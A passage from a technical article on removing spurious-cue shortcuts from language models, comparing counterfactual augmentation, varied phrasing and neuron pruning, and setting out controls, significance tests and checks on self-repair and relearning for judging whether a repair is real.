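Another way to balance the data is counterfactual augmentation, which adds edited copies of training examples, such as a pizza review with its verdict reversed. Suppose 90 of 100 pizza reviews are positive. Reversing each one adds 10 positive and 90 negative reviews, so mentioning pizza no longer predicts the verdict. If the team reverses only half of the original reviews, chosen at random, about 95 of the resulting 150 (63%) will be positive, so pizza will still predict praise.

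Editors need to know the cue to make edits that keep the verdict, such as swapping pizza for sushi, but not to make edits that reverse it, because those leave everything else in place. Either kind of edit can introduce a new cue if the editors have habits, such as always reversing a verdict with "not". Writing the edits by hand is also slow, as it is for contrast sets, and training usually requires many more edits than testing.

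PAWS provides some evidence of transfer, since training DIIN on word-swapped Quora pairs also improved its score on Wikipedia pairs. But the same kind of program generated both sets. BERT's failure on withheld HANS templates also shows that a model can learn a new shortcut from the added examples. The best evidence for a more recent language model comes from Murray and colleagues, who reduced false corrections by adding questions about real inventions.

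Varied phrasing is the corresponding remedy for links between sentence pattern and subject area, and Shaib and colleagues call for more of it within each domain. How the team distributes the phrasings matters. Suppose there are 17 equally common domains, each with k templates of its own that it uses equally often. For a template t and its domain d,

P(t | d) / P(t) = (1/k) / (1/(17k)) = 17

however large k is. More templates make each one rarer and perhaps harder to learn, but every template still identifies its domain. To break the link, the domains have to share templates.

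### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What the team must know about the cue | Labels | Compute | Original training data | Evidence of cross-domain gains in language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning neurons or layers by accuracy | Nothing | Right answers for ten to 1,500 target examples | Minutes to hours, no retraining | Not needed | Mixed: gains mostly on the task that guided the pruning |
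| Removing features that a person judges irrelevant | Enough to recognise it | Right answers in the source data | Training sparse autoencoders, unless they exist | Needed to find the features | None: tested on balanced data of the same kind |
| Dropping the hardest examples | Nothing if it is weak, which examples contain it if it is strong | Right answers, and group labels for a strong cue | One short run to rank examples, one full run | Needed | None: the only text result is on MNLI |
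| Memorisation-guided selection | Nothing, if networks learn it first | Right answers | Two runs to rank examples, one on the selection | Needed | None: images only |
| Retraining the last layer | Which held-out examples contain it, in the most effective version | Group labels for a small held-out set | Minutes or less | Not needed | None: tested within the same datasets |
| Counterfactual examples | Nothing if the edits reverse the answer | Right answers for the edited copies | Many hours of editing, one full run | Needed | Some: from Quora to Wikipedia, in a network older than BERT |
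| Varied phrasing | That it lies in the phrasing | None beyond the original ones | Rewriting, one full run | Needed | No direct test |

For a classifier, retraining the last layer is the natural first attempt, because it takes little compute and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Changing the training data makes most sense when the team did the fine-tuning itself and can repeat it.

Continuing to train a network on cleaned data is not an adequate substitute for retraining it from scratch. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by deleting every example with the cue and training existing networks for another 70 epochs, the length of the original training. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before. If a language model picked up a cue in pretraining, retraining from scratch would mean repeating the pretraining,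 which very few teams have the data or the money to do. Network pruning avoids this, and it can also be applied to models whose developers have not released their training data.

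## Checking that a claimed repair is real

Pruning takes so little time that a team can try hundreds of versions of a model. Ali and colleagues compare 256 settings in a single search. Some versions will score higher by luck, and others because pruning has made them more likely to output a different answer word. To tell whether a higher score comes from a weakened shortcut instead, a team has to make most of its decisions before pruning.

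### The procedure

1. Name the cue, and edit it in some examples to confirm that the unpruned model relies on it.
2. Set aside five sets of data with no examples in common: one for locating parts, one for choosing settings, an in-domain test, a target test, and a third domain that nobody looks at until the end.
3. Write down what will count as success.
4. Prune, using only the first two sets.
5. Build the control versions described below from the same two sets.
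6. Run every version once on the three test sets. Report all the scores before and after, including those that fell, and the number of settings tried.

The in-domain test should contain as many cue-conflicting as cue-aligned examples, because a random sample would contain few conflicting ones. If the team chooses its settings on target examples, the third domain becomes the only cross-domain test. The cue shouldn't predict the answer in the third domain, because if it did, a real repair could lower the score there. If the team changes a setting after seeing the third-domain results, it needs a new third domain.

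The success criterion has to allow some loss in the source domain, but without a limit fixed in advance, a team can excuse any loss as a side effect of the repair. A reasonable criterion sets a minimum gain on cue-conflicting examples and a maximum loss on the source domain. It also requires a gain in a third domain that is too large to be chance and larger than the controls achieve.

### Four controls

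One control is to prune random parts of the model, using the same search as the method being tested. If the method tried 256 settings and kept the best, the control should try 256 random cuts of the same sizes and keep the best on the same data. Otherwise, gains that come from choosing the best of many attempts will be mistaken for gains from the method. Researchers should also repeat the whole random search. If they repeat it 20 times, a method that is no better than chance has only a 1 in 21 probability of beating every search. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that its method always retained more accuracy than random pruning, but it used only two random seeds, too few to show how much the results of random cuts vary.

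Random neurons are often nearly inactive, so removing them may change almost nothing. A second control therefore removes the same number of neurons from the same layer, choosing ones that are about as active as those pruned in the repair but don't respond to the cue. If this also raises accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, the gain probably comes from disturbing the layer rather than from removing the cue.

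The third control corrects for a preference for one answer word by refitting the threshold between the two answers for both the unpruned and pruned models. The team should also count how often each model gives each answer, because a shift in which answer a model prefers can raise or lower its accuracy. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA-7B's accuracy on PAWS stayed near 44.24% until more than half of the weights had been removed, then rose to 55.75% at 80%. The paper describes this as robustness with a slight improvement. However, the two figures add up to almost exactly 100, as one would expect if the model gave one answer to every pair at first and the other answer to every pair at the end. On BoolQ, the same model fell from 77.53% to 37.86%, about what it would score by always answering "no".

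The fourth control is to lightly fine-tune the unpruned model on the labelled examples that guided the pruning. If this model does as well as the pruned one on every test, pruning may still have weakened the shortcut, but it has no advantage over ordinary training. The control matters even more when a repair combines pruning with fine-tuning. Siam and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics model after removing 35% of its feed-forward neurons, and its accuracy rose from 57.85% to 73.84%. They didn't fine-tune the unpruned model in the same way, so the result shows that the pruned model can recover, but not that pruning helped.

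### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to repair the restaurant classifier that relies on the dish. The team uses 200 source reviews to locate neurons and 300 target reviews to choose the layer and the share of neurons to remove. It then tests on 1,000 reviews each from the source, the target and a third domain, a delivery app where the dish does not predict the verdict. The table gives invented results in per cent, with the random column averaged over 20 searches.

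| Test | Before | After pruning | Random neurons, same search | Other neurons, equal number | New threshold only | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, cue-aligned | 94.0 | 90.0 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| Source, cue-conflicting | 54.0 | 68.0 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Source, usual 90:10 mix | 90.0 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Target | 70.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 77.5 |
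| Third domain | 72.0 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 73.5 |
| Answers that change when the dish changes | 36.0 | 19.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 26.0 |

Pruning has weakened the shortcut but not removed it. The gap between cue-aligned and cue-conflicting reviews has fallen from 40 points to 22, and swapping the dish still changes almost a fifth of the answers. Fine-tuning gives the best target score but gains only 1.5 points in the third domain, so most of what it learned seems specific to the target. (If the team will only ever use the model on the target, it should choose fine-tuning anyway.)

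The next step is to check whether the four-point gain in the third domain could be chance. Both versions answered the same 1,000 reviews, so a paired test looks only at the reviews where one was right and the other wrong. Say pruning corrected 90 answers and spoiled 50. If it made no difference on average, each of those 140 changes would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the difference with what chance would produce:

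z = (90 − 50) / √(90 + 50) ≈ 3.4

If pruning has no effect on accuracy, the probability of a value this far from zero is about 0.0007. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1.7 to 6.3 points. A test that treated the two scores as separate samples would give z ≈ 2.0 and a probability of about 0.04, because it ignores how often the two versions agree.

The same four-point gain would be much less convincing if pruning had corrected 240 answers and spoiled 200, because z would then be 40/√440 ≈ 1.9, just short of the usual 5% standard. The team should also run the paired test against the controls. If the pruned and fine-tuned versions differ on 145 third-domain reviews, the pruned version's lead of 2.5 points gives z ≈ 2.1, which narrowly meets that standard.

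The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 reviews are independent. Ten edited copies of one review, or ten sentences from one HANS template, provide less evidence than ten unrelated examples. The test accounts only for chance in the sampling of reviews. It can't show what would happen with another training run, another choice of pruning examples or another domain.

### Four patterns of change

| What changes | Most likely explanation | What would support it |
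|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflicting and third-domain scores rise | Pruning weakened the shortcut | Fewer answers change when the team edits the cue |
| Only the target score rises | Pruning adapted the model to the target | Light fine-tuning on the same examples has a similar effect |
| All scores rise by about the same amount | Pruning had a general effect or improved the format of the answers | The gain disappears with a new threshold or more lenient scoring |
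| The source score falls and nothing rises | Pruning damaged the model | Scores on unrelated tasks fall too |

Ali and colleagues' results could fit any of the first three patterns. Lucie's large gain on MMLU after layer removal is probably an example of the third.

Results will often be mixed. If accuracy rises on cue-conflicting examples but not in the third domain, pruning may have helped only with the kind of sentence in the challenge set, as it did for the BERT subnetwork that improved on "if" sentences and failed on swapped roles. Another possibility is that pruning weakened the shortcut, but something else, such as slang, causes most of the third-domain errors. Before pruning, the team can estimate how much of the drop in accuracy comes from each cause, which gives an idea of how large a gain to expect.

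If a model's accuracy rises on examples where the cue conflicts with the correct label but falls by the same amount on examples where the cue matches it, the model may have stopped using the cue without getting better at the task.

### Sensitivity to the pruning examples

A repair that works with one adaptation set may fail with another. Ding and colleagues pruned several models with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input and removes the lowest-scoring weights. They changed only the texts used to measure the inputs, then tested the models on Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative:

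| Model | Newspaper text (PTB) | Wikipedia (WikiText2) | Pronoun puzzles (WNLI) | Film reviews (SST2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.90% | 95.85% | 59.79% | 50.00% |
| OPT-30B | 71.28% | 61.36% | 86.14% | 74.54% |

Llama-3-8B did no better than chance on sentiment after researchers pruned it with sentiment examples, but very well after they pruned it with newspaper text. The best pruning examples for OPT-30B were nearly the worst for Llama-3-8B. A team therefore can't assume that examples resembling the task are safe to prune with, or that a set that worked for one model will work for another.

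Wanda prunes to shrink a model and removes far more of it than Ali and colleagues did, so these differences are probably larger than a team would see when removing a few neurons. Ali and colleagues' BoolQ results hardly varied between five sets of examples, but all five sets came from the same task. Changing the examples also had a small effect in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where the team removed half the weights of Qwen-3 32B. Adding examples from the tested tasks and adjusting the pruning scores to account for them raised average accuracy from 67.34% to 68.36%, though accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

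A practical check is to repeat the whole procedure with at least five adaptation sets and report the average and worst results. If possible, one of those sets should come from a different source. If the test data were used to choose the best set, they would no longer be separate from the data used to make the repair.

### How much a model can lose

Siam and colleagues looked for the point at which pruning becomes destructive in versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics or code. They gave each neuron the score

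S = (μ_target − μ_other) / (σ + ε)

where μ_target is its average activity on the specialism, μ_other its average activity on question answering and dialogue, σ the spread of its activity, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then removed the lowest-scoring neurons from every layer and tested mathematics on GSM8K and code on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Share of neurons removed | 7B mathematics | 1.5B mathematics | 7B code | 1.5B code |
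|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.47% | 84.00% | 85.37% | 62.80% |
| 5% | 93.25% | 82.49% | 81.71% | 47.56% |
| 15% | 89.16% | 76.50% | 74.39% | 38.41% |
| 20% | 85.67% | 68.92% | 65.85% | 32.93% |
| 35% | 57.85% | 22.37% | 43.29% | 6.71% |

They put the limit at 15% to 20% of neurons, beyond which accuracy falls more steeply but doesn't collapse. This limit is only a rough guide. The smaller code model lost 15 points at the first cut, while the larger mathematics model held up fairly well until they had removed a quarter of its neurons. Each result also comes from a single run.

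Which neurons a team removes can matter more than how many. When Siam and colleagues removed the highest-scoring neurons instead, the models came close to failure with 5% removed and lost all accuracy on the task they specialised in at about 10%, while performance on question answering and dialogue stayed fairly stable. The original procedure, by contrast, changed the answers on those other tasks more than random pruning did, which a team that tested only mathematics would have missed.

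Measuring accuracy alone also missed another fault. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved 68.69% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in endless repetition, compared with less than 1% for the unpruned model. Often the pruned model gave the right answer and then failed to stop. The check for side effects should therefore include unrelated tasks and some free-form answers, with counts of how often the model repeats itself or fails to stop.

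These percentages don't transfer directly to the repairs in earlier sections, because Ali and colleagues pruned a single layer, while Siam and colleagues cut every layer. The safest approach is to increase the cut in small steps, measure the side effects at each step on the data used to choose settings, and stop well before the decline steepens.

### Compensation by later layers

Removing a part of a model often changes the output by less than the part's own contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit for the model's preferred answer. Some later attention layers contributed more to that answer, and some later feed-forward blocks, which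 normally lower its logit, lowered it less.

Compensation isn't limited to whole layers or factual questions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They measured the compensation as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In practice, self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

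Some of this happens without any other head or neuron responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose we ablate a head whose direct effect was 0.5, the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide. They also advise against zero ablation because it can change the size of the residual stream the most.

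None of these experiments removed a spurious cue. But if neurons that carry the dish cue behave the same way, later parts of the model could preserve some of the cue's influence after those neurons are pruned. A neuron's score before pruning therefore doesn't show how much the model will rely on the cue afterwards. To measure that, the team has to edit the dish again and count how many of the pruned model's answers change.

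Researchers disagree about whether later parts react to the loss at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they don't. The study used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal from a matching statement with the opposite answer). A later part's contribution to the right verdict roughly followed a straight line:

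E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.7 (invented values), a later part subtracts 0.5 from the right verdict in the intact model and adds 0.2 when the signal is neutral. The part looks like a backup that switched on, but it follows the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the original signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the responses at two values in between fairly well. This is good evidence that the response is gradual rather than a sudden switch, but it comes mainly from one task and one position in the text.

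The same approach reveals a hazard of pruning. Setting a neuron to the value v puts its signal at

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of its activity on the two matching statements, and Δ is its activity on the other statement minus its activity on the current one. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to zero gives λ = −4 for true statements and +4 for false ones. Pruning has then given every statement an extreme version of the "false" signal instead of removing the signal, and the model will tend to answer "false". Refitting the threshold should detect such a bias. An engineer could avoid it by fixing the neuron at 4, which requires only a constant added to the layer's output.

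### Relearning after further training

Retraining can also undo a repair. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half, and retrained the models on the original task. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

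| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost all of its performance within two epochs. The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in its last layers, but after retraining such neurons were most common in a middle layer. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began responding to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with related meanings can readily take over a removed concept, though they caution that the relationship isn't clear.

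The experiment made relearning easy, because the retraining data directly rewarded the removed concept. Pruning half of a network is also a crude way to remove one concept, and in DistilGPT2, random pruning did more damage than targeted pruning. The results therefore show that pruning doesn't prevent relearning, but they don't show how quickly a larger model would relearn a shortcut from data where the cue is only mildly useful. *BLOCK-EM* penalised chosen features instead of pruning them, and the unwanted behaviour also returned after prolonged fine-tuning.

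A team that expects to train its model further can test whether a repair will last by fine-tuning copies of the pruned and unpruned models on the same new data and measuring cue-conflicting accuracy every few hundred examples. In the restaurant example, the pruned model starts at 68% and the unpruned one at 54%. If the pruned model's score soon falls back towards 54%, the later training has restored the shortcut. The team should run the test once with ordinary source reviews, where the dish still predicts the verdict, and once with reviews where it doesn't. If the shortcut returns only with the ordinary reviews, the team can protect the repair by balancing the dish across verdicts in its later training data.
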